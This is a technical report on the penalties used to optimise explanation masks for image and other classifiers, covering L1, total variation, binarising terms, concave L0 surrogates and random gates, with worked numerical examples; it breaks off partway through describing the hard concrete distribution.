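# Sparsity and Smoothness Penalties in Mask-Based Explanations: L0 Approximations, L1 and Total Variation

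## What an explanation mask is and why it must be regularised

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a score for each label, for example 0.95 for "robin". Attribution methods try to find which parts of the input the score depended on. Many of them use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Mask-based methods make larger changes by removing parts of the picture and running the model again. They look for a small part that is enough to keep the prediction, or a small part whose removal destroys it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski et al., 2026) prefers this approach because a pixel can have a large gradient even when the same information is present elsewhere in the image, so sensitivity to a pixel does not show whether the model needed it.

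An explanation mask is an array of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each element of the input, such as a pixel or a word. Each number sets how much of that element to keep.

Two groups published this formulation in parallel in 2017. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) optimised a separate mask for each image by gradient descent. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) trained a second network to output the mask, using a similar objective. Earlier researchers had covered parts of images with grey squares at fixed positions, which measures the effect of each region alone and can miss the combined effect of several regions.

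### The masking operation

Write x for the input, m for the mask and r for the fill, which is whatever replaces the removed part. The masked input is

m·x + (1 − m)·r

computed element by element. Where m is 1 the original passes through, and where m is 0 only the fill remains. With a black fill, a pixel of brightness 200 becomes 200, 60 or 0 for mask values of 1, 0.3 and 0. With a mid-grey fill of 128 it becomes 200, about 150 or 128.

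Fong and Vedaldi tried three fills: an average colour, random noise and a blurred copy of the picture. The amount of blur can also vary with the mask value. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), a pixel with mask value m receives a blur whose width is proportional to 1 − m.

No choice of fill for the masked region is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that painting a region green may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals that often stand on it, such as giraffes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, observe that an oval piece of a picture on a plain canvas may pass for a balloon. Blur avoids such hard outlines, but it removes little from a seashore or a mountain range, which has little fine detail. Dabkowski and Gal therefore chose the fill at random during training, using a blurred copy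 of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. Trędowicz and colleagues mix a blurred copy with a heavily distorted one.

The choice of fill can change which inputs the explanation keeps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the output at (1, 1) of a model that multiplies its two inputs. Their example concerns a gradient method, but it also applies to masks. With the fill (0, 0), a mask must keep both inputs to preserve the output of 1. If the fill is (1, 0), the mask only needs to keep the second input, because the fill already supplies the first input's value of 1.

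### Preservation and deletion

A mask can be optimised for preservation or deletion. Preservation means finding the smallest part of the input that must be kept for the model to give the same answer, while deletion means finding the smallest part that must be removed for the model to stop giving it. Since m marks what is kept, the size of a deletion mask is the amount removed, 1 − m.

Dabkowski and Gal call the two results the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region, and their photograph of seals shows how much the two can differ in size. The sufficient region is tiny and contains a single seal, with parts of a face and whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise it, yet the classifier is over 90% confident. The destroying region is much larger, because the evidence for seals is spread over the picture and all of it must be removed. Redundant evidence thus gives small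 preservation masks and large deletion masks. The product model with the fill (0, 0) shows the opposite pattern, because preserving the output requires both inputs, while deleting either one brings it to zero.

Fong and Vedaldi compared the two kinds of mask by eye in the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper and preferred deletion. They argue that an image always contains some evidence that can be removed, whereas the score of an image that starts low is hard to raise without creating artefacts. Other researchers use one mask for both purposes. The hybrid form in Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's paper maximises the score of the kept part minus the score of the removed part. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compares a single mask with two separate ones, and reports 7.4 seconds per sample for the single mask and 19.1 for the pair.

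### Trivial masks and the general objective

Suppose the search for a mask uses only the model's prediction. In preservation, a mask of all ones leaves the input unchanged, so the output is unchanged too. *FLEXtime* (2024), a method for time series, and *P-TAME* (2025), one for images, both give this as the reason for adding another term to the objective. In deletion, a mask of all zeros replaces the whole picture, including the robin, with fill. These masks are available for any picture and any model, so they carry no information about either.

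If the prediction term rewards a high score instead of an unchanged one, the all-ones mask may not be the best solution. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi found that about 15% of a porcupine picture scored higher than the whole picture. In such a case, a search for the highest score would select whichever mask exaggerates the score most, and the prediction term would still not favour a small mask.

The usual remedy is to minimise a sum:

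prediction term + λ1·size(m) + λ2·roughness(m)

The prediction term is low when the model's output meets the goal of the search. For preservation, the term may be the negative of the class score or the squared difference between the outputs before and after masking. For deletion, it may be the class score. The weights λ1 and λ2 determine how strongly the objective penalises the mask's size and raggedness, respectively.

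A hypothetical preservation example on a 100-pixel image illustrates the effect of the size term. The prediction term is 1 minus the score, the size term is the fraction of pixels kept, and the roughness term is omitted.

| Pixels kept | Score | Total, λ1 = 0 | Total, λ1 = 0.5 | Total, λ1 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | **0.05** | 0.55 | 5.05 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.07 | **0.17** | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.425 | **0.65** |
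| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With no size term, keeping the full picture is optimal by a margin of 0.02. A moderate weight selects the 20 pixels that preserve nearly all of the model's response, a heavy one selects 5 pixels that preserve it poorly, and at λ1 = 20 the empty mask would be optimal. The explanation therefore depends partly on a number the user chose. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi object to the sum because model response, area and regularity have no common unit, so it is unclear what trade-off the weights express.

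Size alone does not separate 20 pixels in one patch from 20 pixels strewn over the picture. The roughness term does, and Fong and Vedaldi added theirs after finding that masks without it could exploit artefacts of the network instead of covering the object. Dabkowski and Gal's objective contains all of these parts:

λ1·TV(m) + λ2·average(m) − log p(kept part) + λ3·p(removed part)^λ4

Here p is the probability of the class, so the third term handles preservation and the fourth handles deletion. In their numbering, λ1 belongs to roughness and λ2 to size. They set the exponent λ4 to 0.3 in their ImageNet experiments. A leftover probability of 0.01 then still adds about 0.25 to the objective before weighting, so the search keeps reducing it.

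Most of this report concerns three penalties used for the size and roughness terms. The L1 penalty favours a small sum of mask values. The L0 norm counts the nonzero elements, so minimising it favours a mask with few of them. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so minimising it favours a mask in which neighbouring values are similar.

### From a yes-or-no choice to a value between 0 and 1

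The most natural mask contains only zeros and ones, since a pixel is either part of the explanation or not. An image of H by W pixels has 2^(H×W) such masks. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, this number has more than 15,000 digits, so nobody can try them all.

Cleverer search does not avoid this difficulty in general. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple version with binary inputs, a yes-or-no classifier and a random fill. A set of inputs counts as relevant if fixing it preserves the classifier's answer with at least a stated probability. The paper shows that deciding whether a relevant set of a given size exists is complete for the complexity class NP^PP. Roughly, there are too many sets to go through, and checking even one of them means averaging over a huge number of fills.

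Approximating the smallest set is hard too. Keeping all d inputs gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. Their proof builds a classifier from a logical formula. If some assignment makes the formula true, a small set of inputs secures the classifier's answer; otherwise, only a very large set does. An algorithm that always came near the smallest set could therefore determine whether the formula can be made true, a problem for which no fast method is known. This is a worst-case result about circuits built for the proof. The problem may be much easier for a trained network and an ordinary photograph, but that isn't guaranteed.

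Researchers therefore relax the mask by letting each element take any value from 0 to 1. The masked input then changes smoothly with m, so they can use gradient descent. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) replaces a 0/1 mask that has a limit on its L0 norm with a mask in [0, 1] that has an L1 penalty. The relaxed problem may not be convex, so gradient descent may stop at different masks from different starting points. Fong and Vedaldi tried several starting masks and got the best results with a centred disc just large enough to suppress the score by 99%.

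A relaxed mask value such as 0.3 can be read in more than one way. Under the masking formula, it is a blend of 30% original and 70% fill. Macdonald and colleagues treat it as a degree of relevance. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes learnable masks in terms of the probability of removing a feature. These readings can give different results. For example, suppose a model returns 1 if a pixel is brighter than 100 and 0 otherwise, the pixel's brightness is 200, and the fill is black. Blending with a mask value of 0.3 gives a brightness of 60, so the model returns 0. If 0.3 is instead the probability of keeping the pixel, the model returns 1 in 30% of runs.

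De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), working on text in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, take the stricter view that any mask value above zero leaks information. A word's vector multiplied by 0.3 still identifies the word, so on this view 0.3 is much closer in effect to 1 than to 0. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) raises a different concern, that half-blended images lie far from natural ones and a classifier may put them in another class.

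Several methods push the mask back towards 0 and 1. *EXP-CAM* (2025) adds a penalty of m − m² for each mask element, which is 0 when m is 0 or 1 and highest when m is 0.5. Trędowicz and colleagues rescale the mask to limit its average and then clip it at 1, so a higher value for one pixel leaves less for the others. They report nearly binary masks. Rounding a soft mask after the search is riskier because it produces an input that the search may never have evaluated, and only running the model again can show whether the prediction still holds.

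### One mask at a time, or a network that produces them

Fong and Vedaldi's approach solves a new optimisation problem for every picture, using 300 steps by default, while Trędowicz and colleagues use 2,000. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained an explainer network on 250,000 ImageNet pictures to minimise the same kind of objective on average. The trained network produces a mask in a single pass and handles more than a hundred pictures a second.

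Whether training an explainer saves time depends on how many explanations one needs. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports about 4.5 hours of training on four GPUs for one vision model. Its total time, including training, became lower than that of a method that optimises for each sample after roughly 1,200 explanations, and lower than that of two faster methods after about 14,000 and 19,000.

The masks differ in more than the computation they require. Dabkowski and Gal argue that a mask fitted to one picture overfits it, and needs so much smoothing to compensate that it comes out blurry. De Cao and colleagues describe another problem, which they call hindsight bias. They trained a model to judge whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input returned a single 8, which preserves the answer, although the model must have counted both digits to be right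 more than 99% of the time. Their explainer network, which predicts from the model's internal states what can be removed, kept all the 8s and 1s.

Explainer networks can learn what usually matters in pictures instead of what mattered to the classifier. Dabkowski and Gal's network at first ignored the class it was supposed to explain and always masked the dominant object. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by supplying a false class 30% of the time and penalising any mask the network produced in those cases.

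The risk grows when the predictor is trained together with the explainer. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) gives the example of a café whose profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If the explainer sets the temperature to zero only on warm days, the predictor learns to treat zero as a code for warm, and temperature drops out of the explanation although it matters every day. A model that is already trained cannot learn such a code. To prevent theoversight, the paper replaces masked values with random draws from the values each feature normally takes.

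### The insertion and deletion tests

Many papers compare masks by two scores that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the class-probability curve, where a smaller area is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a larger area is better.

The fill matters here too. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant colour but insert pixels into a blurred image. Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so squaring every mask value leaves the scores unchanged but shrinks the L1 penalty. A strictly 0/1 mask gives only two ranks, so the pixels within each rank must be ordered by some other method.

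## L1 penalties: limiting the total amount of mask

The L1 norm of an array is the sum of the absolute values of its elements. A mask has no negative values, so its L1 norm is simply their sum, and the penalty is

λ·(m1 + m2 + … + mn)

Raising a mask element by 0.1 adds 0.1λ to the penalty, whether the element goes from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.9 to 1, and wherever it is in the picture. For a deletion mask, the penalty sums 1 − m instead. Dabkowski and Gal's objective uses the average rather than the sum, which changes only the scale of the weight. For a mask of 224 by 224 elements, a weight of 0.0001 on the sum has the same effect as a weight of about 5 on the average.

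*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the L1 penalty as encouraging masks to be "small in aggregate". A mask can be small in aggregate if only a few of its elements are on, or if many have small values. For example, a mask with ten pixels at 1 and a mask with a hundred pixels at 0.1 have the same L1 penalty if all their other pixels are 0.

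### The optimality rule

Take a preservation mask and change one element while the others stay fixed. The marginal benefit of the element is the rate at which the prediction term falls as the mask value rises. The penalty charges λ per unit. Where the marginal benefit is above λ, raising the value improves the objective, and where it is below λ, lowering the value does. If each further increase helps less than the one before, the best value is

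- 0, if the marginal benefit at 0 is below λ;
- 1, if the marginal benefit at 1 is above λ;
- otherwise, the value at which the marginal benefit equals λ.

The marginal benefit of keeping more of one pixel depends on how much of the other pixels the mask keeps, so these conditions must hold for all mask elements at once.

When the mask blends a pixel with a fill, the chain rule gives the marginal benefit as the model's gradient at the blended pixel times the difference between the original pixel and the fill. This difference is zero for a pixel that already has the fill's colour, so with a black fill, any positive λ removes a black pixel from the mask, even if the model relies on that pixel being black.

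For some elements, each increase in the mask value m adds more benefit than the last, and the point where the marginal benefit equals λ can then be the worst value. Suppose the benefit is m² and λ is 0.5. The marginal benefit, 2m, equals λ at m = 0.25, where the benefit minus the penalty is lowest. Gradient descent goes to 0 from any start below 0.25 and to 1 from any start above it. The best value is 1, where the benefit exceeds the penalty by 0.5, but a search that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.

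In ordinary regression, the L1 penalty produces exact zeros because its slope jumps from −λ to λ at zero. A mask value cannot go below zero, so its zeros come from the boundary of the allowed range. In many implementations, mask values never reach that boundary. For example, *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which explains neural networks that work on graphs, uses one mask value for each graph link. It computes each value with a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one strictly between 0 and 1, and removes the low values with a threshold at the end.

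### Linear and saturating evidence

If evidence adds up linearly, an L1 penalty gives an almost binary mask. Suppose four pixels have benefits of 5, 3, 2 and 1 when fully kept, and proportionally less when partly kept. With a penalty weight of λ = 2.5, the best mask fully keeps the first two pixels and drops the others. Only a pixel whose benefit exactly equals λ could take a value in between.

Limiting the total amount of mask gives nearly the same result. This is a fractional knapsack problem: filling a container of fixed capacity with the most valuable goods, where an item may be cut to fit. With a limit of 2.5, the best mask keeps the pixels worth 5 and 3 and half of the pixel worth 2. If no two pixels have the same value, at most one is partly kept.

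Partial mask values become common when evidence saturates, that is, when the first part of a pixel's brightness gives most of the benefit. Suppose each of ten pixels independently contributes 1 − exp(−5m) at mask value m. The marginal benefit is 5·exp(−5m), which falls from 5 at m = 0 to about 0.03 at m = 1. With λ = 1, the marginal benefit equals the penalty at m = ln 5 / 5 ≈ 0.32. All ten pixels settle at this value, so the mask's sum is 3.2 while its count of nonzero elements is 10.

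| λ | Value of each pixel | Sum of the mask | Nonzero pixels | Benefit per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 7.8 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A larger L1 weight fades all ten pixels equally until they vanish at the same time. If the penalty is instead 0.5 for each nonzero pixel, regardless of its value, brightening a pixel that is already on adds no penalty, so the best value is 1. Each pixel then has a benefit of 0.993 and a net gain of 0.493, so all ten stay fully visible.

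Saturation can also make L1 mask values rank pixels in the wrong order of importance. If another pixel contributes 1 − exp(−20m) and λ = 1, its best mask value is ln 20 / 20 ≈ 0.15, where its benefit is 0.95. A pixel at 0.32 with a benefit of 0.80 contributes less but has more than twice the mask value.

If the ten pixels carry the same evidence, L1 does not determine which of them to keep. If the benefit is 1 − exp(−5s), where s is the sum of their mask values, the best sum is again 0.32, but one pixel at 0.32 and ten at 0.032 are equally good. The count penalty of 0.5 would keep a single pixel at 1.

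The prediction term can cause saturation even when the model is linear. If a model's output equals m for a single pixel, and we measure the change in output by its square, the objective is (1 − m)² + λm. For λ up to 2, this is smallest at m = 1 − λ/2, so λ = 0.4 gives m = 0.8.

Research on sparse autoencoders calls this effect shrinkage. A sparse autoencoder represents a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features, often with an L1 penalty on how strongly each feature is active. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that the reconstruction error is lowest at the full activation and the penalty is lowest at zero, so the best value lies in between. The autoencoder then underestimates how strongly features are active without necessarily using fewer of them. To correct this, the paper separates the choice of active features from the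 estimate of their strength, so that the penalty acts mainly on the choice. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still treats shrinkage as a defect of L1 training that can distort the reconstruction.

### How much dimming image classifiers tolerate

Image classifiers saturate as a whole picture brightens. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) scaled the brightness of thirty random ImageNet pictures from zero to the original and recorded GoogLeNet's class score. For most pictures, the score had levelled off by 20% of the original brightness. Scores before the final conversion to probabilities also levelled off, so the conversion alone does not explain the result.

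In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) scaled pictures from a constant image up to the original and measured the scale at which the class score, before conversion to a probability, had completed 90% of its rise. The average was 0.28 for Inception-v3, 0.38 for ResNet-50 and 0.49 for VGG-19. Scaling a picture this way is equivalent to applying a uniform mask with a constant fill. For Inception-v3, such a mask would keep most of the score with 28% of the full picture's L1 penalty.

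Neither experiment optimised a mask, and a selective mask may have an even lower L1 penalty than uniform dimming. In one of *EXP-CAM*'s examples, about 5% of a dog picture preserves the label for a ResNet-18 network. L1 would favour that mask over dimming the whole picture to 0.28 if both met the prediction goal equally well. Dimming may then appear within the selected region instead, because its pixels can saturate too.

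Faint changes in a deletion mask can disrupt the prediction even though they add little to the L1 penalty. Lowering every element of a 224 by 224 mask from 1 to 0.99 adds about the same penalty as removing 500 pixels completely. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a picture almost imperceptibly but stops the classifier from recognising a tabby cat. Such a mask exploits a weakness of the classifier and does little to locate the cat.

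### Replacing L1 with a target distribution

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, object that uniform dimming can often satisfy the L1 penalty without selecting any features. Their system trains a mask generator and a classifier together, and fills the removed part of the picture with noise that has the picture's mean and spread.

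Joint training may make dimming easier, because a classifier that trains on dimmed pictures could learn to rely on parts of the picture with low mask values. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), a method for graphs, freezes the model that evaluates its masks because a model that kept learning could similarly come to rely on graph links with low mask values.

Formby and colleagues replace L1 with a penalty on the distribution of mask values. They use the beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has a density proportional to

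m^(α−1)·(1 − m)^(β−1)

When α and β are both below 1, the density is highest at the two ends. For each mask, they calculate the mean μ and variance v of its values and fit a beta distribution to them:

c = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1, α = μc, β = (1 − μ)c

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fitted distribution is from a target distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The target's mean is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

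Two masks with this mean have the same L1 penalty but can have different beta penalties. For a nearly uniform mask with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted parameters are about 5.5 and 13.9, and the distribution is a single hump near 0.28. Its divergence from the target is about 1.5. For a mask with most values near 0 or 1 and a variance of 0.12, which matches the target, the divergence is close to zero. The beta penalty grows without limit as a mask becomes completely uniform and its variance approaches zero.

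Unlike L1, the beta penalty also discourages masks smaller than the target, which is the same for every picture. The other terms in the objective still influence mask size. Over 500 ImageNet pictures, the average mask value was about 0.5, well above 0.29. On abdominal ultrasound scans, the generator could meet the target largely by masking the black background, which left most of the scan in the explanation. Formby and colleagues conclude that the target may need tuning for each task.

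Their experiments confirm that the system needs some size term, but they do not establish that the beta penalty is better than L1, because no version was trained with L1 in its place. When they removed the sparsity term on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, the masks became almost uniformly white and the insertion score fell from 61.06 to 27.35.

### Terms that make mask values binary

A less drastic change is to keep L1 and add a term that penalises intermediate values, such as *EXP-CAM*'s |m − m²|. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) combines this term with L1 for medical images, including tissue slides and brain scans.

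Let μ now be the weight on the added term rather than the mean of the mask. Raising a mask value m then changes the total penalty at a rate of λ + μ(1 − 2m), which falls from λ + μ near m = 0 to λ − μ near m = 1. The added term therefore makes it harder to start switching a pixel on, but easier to raise a value already near 1 the rest of the way. If μ is so large that every value ends at 0 or 1, the added term vanishes and L1 adds λ for each pixel kept, exactly like a count penalty.

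A moderate μ may leave gradient descent stuck at a local optimum. With the earlier benefit 1 − exp(−5m), λ = 0.5 and μ = 1, keeping the pixel whole (m = 1) is best, with a net gain of 0.49. There is also a local optimum near m = 0.39, with a net gain of 0.42, and gradient descent reaches m = 1 only if it starts above about 0.66. The weights also determine whether 0 or 1 gives the higher net gain. With λ = 1 and μ = 4, the best value is 0, so making the mask binary removes all ten dimmed pixels of the earlier example instead of restoring them.

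*EXP-CAM* gives the |m − m²| term a small weight, between about 1% and 26% of the L1 weight in its published examples. In its house finch example the ratio is 2%, which keeps the slope of the combined penalty within 2% of λ. Most of the binarising there probably comes from thresholding with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass sets each mask value to 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeds a threshold, and gives the classifier this binary mask. Because the threshold step has zero slope almost everywhere, ordinary gradients would not reach the soft mask values. The backward pass therefore treats the step as the identity function and passes the gradient through to them.

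Thresholding removes the reward for dimming a pixel, because with a threshold of 0.5, a soft value of 0.32 hides the pixel from the classifier completely. However, the search then follows a gradient that is not the true gradient of the function it is minimising. Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L0 Regularization With BinMask*, found this crude gradient good enough for selecting input features and removing network weights, where their method was competitive with methods designed for each task. They did not study explanations of single predictions.

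Entropy terms are another common way to discourage intermediate values. Ying and colleagues and *RAW-Explainer* both combine a size penalty with one. The entropy of a single mask value is

−m·ln m − (1 − m)·ln(1 − m)

The binary entropy of a mask value m, using natural logarithms, is 0 at m = 0 and m = 1 and about 0.69 at m = 0.5, so it has the same general shape as m − m². It is much steeper near the ends, with a slope of 4.6 at m = 0.01 compared with 0.98 for m − m², so it acts more strongly on values that are already nearly binary.

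Ying and colleagues have another reason to want binary values. They interpret each mask value as the probability that a graph link is present, but they run the model once on the average graph instead of many times on random ones. They justify this shortcut mathematically by assuming that the objective is convex, which they acknowledge is not true for neural networks. If every probability is 0 or 1, the average graph is the only possible graph, so the shortcut introduces no error.

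Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) use a different entropy in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*. They write that L1 often produces masks that are less sharp and harder to interpret. Their method, LAX, rescales the whole mask with a softmax so that its values sum to 1, then penalises the entropy of the result, which measures how evenly the mask is spread over the picture. Masks of all ones and all zeros become identical after the rescaling, and both receive the maximum penalty.

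The softmax entropy does not always favour the smallest mask either. For mask values between 0 and 1 and LAX's temperature of 0.5, it is lowest when about 21% of the elements are 1 and the rest are 0. Singh and colleagues do not directly test their remark about sharpness, because they compare LAX with gradient-based heatmaps such as Grad-CAM and not with a version of LAX that uses L1 instead.

### Where L1 remains useful

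An L1 penalty needs one line of code and one weight, λ, and it does not impose a fixed mask size on every image. Its slope with respect to a mask value is λ everywhere, whereas element-wise entropy becomes arbitrarily steep near 0 and 1. If a sigmoid produces the mask value m, the slope with respect to the sigmoid's input is λm(1 − m). This is 0.25λ at m = 0.5 but only about 0.01λ at m = 0.01, so faint values take a long time to disappear.

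The L1 penalty is also convex. The penalty for the average of two masks equals the average of their penalties, so the L1 term creates no local optima of its own. The binarising terms do create local optima, because averaging two different 0/1 masks produces values of 0.5, which these terms penalise most. The classifier's response still makes the whole problem non-convex, so Fong and Vedaldi describe their gradient descent as a local search.

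A designer can also control when the penalty applies. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* applies an L1 penalty to a preservation mask only if the classifier still labels the kept part correctly, and to a deletion mask only if the classifier mislabels the rest of the image. The penalty therefore does not shrink a mask until the mask meets its condition.

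If each mask value is instead the probability of keeping an element, the values sum to the expected number of elements that a random 0/1 mask keeps. No element is dimmed, because the random mask either keeps it whole or removes it.

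## Differentiable approximations of the L0 norm

An L0 penalty removes the incentive to dim pixels, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Each mask value m adds 0 to the L0 norm if m = 0 and 1 if m is positive. The slope is therefore zero wherever m is positive, so the penalty's gradient does not lower m, even from 0.01 to 0.005. At m = 0 the function jumps and has no slope.

De Cao and colleagues note that the step function that makes a mask binary causes the same problem in the prediction term. Some methods replace the count of nonzero elements with a smooth approximation. Others make the mask random and penalise the probability that each element is on. A third group keeps the step function but uses a surrogate gradient for it.

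### Concave surrogates

A surrogate for the count should rise steeply from zero and then level off. One example is 1 − exp(−m/τ), whose slope is exp(−m/τ)/τ. With τ = 0.1, the slope is 10 at m = 0 and 0.067 at m = 0.5, so the penalty pushes small values strongly towards zero and large values hardly at all. Logarithmic, arctangent and Lp penalties have similar shapes. The table scales each of them to equal 1 at m = 1.

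| Penalty | Value at m = 0.01 | Value at m = 0.1 | Value at m = 0.5 | Slope at m = 0 | Slope at m = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: m | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic: log(1 + m/0.1)/log 11 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 4.2 | 0.70 |
| Lp with p = 0.4: m^0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.76 | infinite | 0.61 |
| Arctangent: atan(m/0.1)/atan 10 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 6.8 | 0.26 |
| Exponential: 1 − exp(−m/0.1) | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.07 |

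L1 penalises ten pixels at 0.1 the same as one pixel at 1. The exponential surrogate penalises the ten pixels 6.3 times as much as the single pixel, and the logarithm penalises them 2.9 times as much. The logarithm also keeps a noticeable slope at large values, so it dims them somewhat. *Sparse Signal Estimation by Maximally Sparse Convex Optimization* (2013) introduces an arctangent penalty to bias large values less.

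These penalties come from signal processing. *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization* (2007) minimises the logarithmic one by solving a series of L1 problems. After each round, every element is reweighted by the slope of the logarithm at its current value, 1/(m + ε). With ε = 0.1, an element at 0.5 gets a weight of 1.7 and an element at 0.01 gets 9.1, so the next round penalises the smaller element much more heavily. The paper notes that the arctangent sometimes works better, but its experiments focus on the logarithm.

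Concave penalties can create local minima that L1 does not have. *Iterative Log Thresholding* (2013) analyses the sum (z − x)² + λ·log(δ + z), in which the squared error is smallest at a target x and the penalty is smallest at zero. With x = 1, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the sum is lowest at z = 0 but has a local minimum at z ≈ 0.68. A search that starts at the target stops at this local minimum instead of reaching zero. The local minimum exists only if x is above √(2λ) − δ, which is 0.9 here, so elements with a smaller x do fall to zero.

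Gradient descent can also get stuck in the other direction, removing a pixel that should be kept. For the earlier pixel with benefit 1 − exp(−5m), consider the exponential surrogate with τ = 0.1 and a weight of 0.8. Keeping the pixel whole is best, with a net gain of 0.19. But gradient descent that starts below m ≈ 0.094 ends at 0, because the penalty rises faster than the benefit in that range.

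The flat part of the curve also slows the removal of irrelevant pixels. Suppose a pixel has no effect on the prediction and its mask value starts at 1. With small steps and the same penalty weight, gradient descent takes about 220 times as long to bring the value to zero under the exponential surrogate with τ = 0.1 as under L1. If the value starts at 0.5, it takes about three times as long. A smaller τ approximates the L0 norm more closely but slows removal further.

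### An Lp penalty with a falling exponent

One remedy is to start with an easy penalty and sharpen it during training. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) is an example that masks a network's weights instead of its input. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. For each input, small auxiliary networks predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and the masked network must still reproduce the original output. This means a subcomponent with g = 0 can be removed partly or fully without changing the output, while one with g = 1 is always kept whole. The size penalty is the sum of g^p.

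Shrinkage does little harm here because g is only a lower limit for the mask. If g falls from 1 to 0.95, training may remove anywhere from 0% to 5% of the subcomponent.

The same design explains why the penalty works even with p = 2, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used for most of their toy models. In a sparse autoencoder, p = 2 would favour splitting one feature of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5, because this would lower the penalty from 1 to 0.5. In the decomposition, both halves of a split subcomponent would still be necessary, each with an importance near 1, so the penalty would double. An ordinary pixel mask behaves more like the autoencoder. If two pixels carry the same evidence and only the sum of their mask values matters, p = 2 favours dimming both.

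Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor of this method to a language model with 67 million parameters. They lowered p steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over 400,000 training steps, because a small p is closer to the L0 count but a large p is much easier to optimise. After 250,000 steps, p passes 1 and the penalty turns from convex to concave. Over the whole run, the penalty's slope grows from 0.02 to 6.3 at g = 0.01 and shrinks from 2 to 0.4 at g = 1, so the penalty shifts from pushing hardest on large importances to pushing hardest on small ones.

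At the end, an average of 205 subcomponents had nonzero importance at each position in the text, about 2% of the roughly 10,000 in use. The importances can be exactly zero because they come from a hard sigmoid, a straight line that goes flat at 0 and 1. An importance could get stuck on a flat part, so Bushnaq and colleagues give those parts a slight slope of 0.01.

### Random gates and the hard concrete distribution

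A random 0/1 mask, whose elements are called gates, gives the count a slope without any smoothing. If each gate is on with probability π, the expected L0 norm changes smoothly with these probabilities, since it is their sum. For a single pixel, the expected score is

π·f(1) + (1 − π)·f(0)

where f(1) and f(0) are the scores with and without the pixel. The slope is f(1) − f(0), so the best π is 1 if the pixel adds more than λ to the score and 0 if it adds less. With many pixels, however, the exact expectation requires running the model on every possible 0/1 mask.

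The REINFORCE estimator needs only a few random masks. It makes each sampled mask more or less likely according to the score it produced. The estimates are correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the score is 0.95 with a pixel and 0.93 without it, and π = 0.5. The true slope is 0.02, but a single draw gives an estimate of either 1.90 or −1.86. Subtracting the average score first would remove the noise in this one-pixel case. In a real picture, the score also varies with all the other gates, so much of the noise remains.

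Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, designed a gate that can be exactly zero and still has a useful gradient. They used it to remove neurons from networks, not to explain predictions. The hard concrete distribution takes four steps:

1. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/β), where σ is the sigmoid. The trainable number log α moves the gate towards on or off, and a lower temperature β pushes more draws towards 0 and 1.
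3. Stretch the result to the interval from γ to ζ, where γ is below 0 and ζ above 1: t = s·(ζ − γ) + γ.
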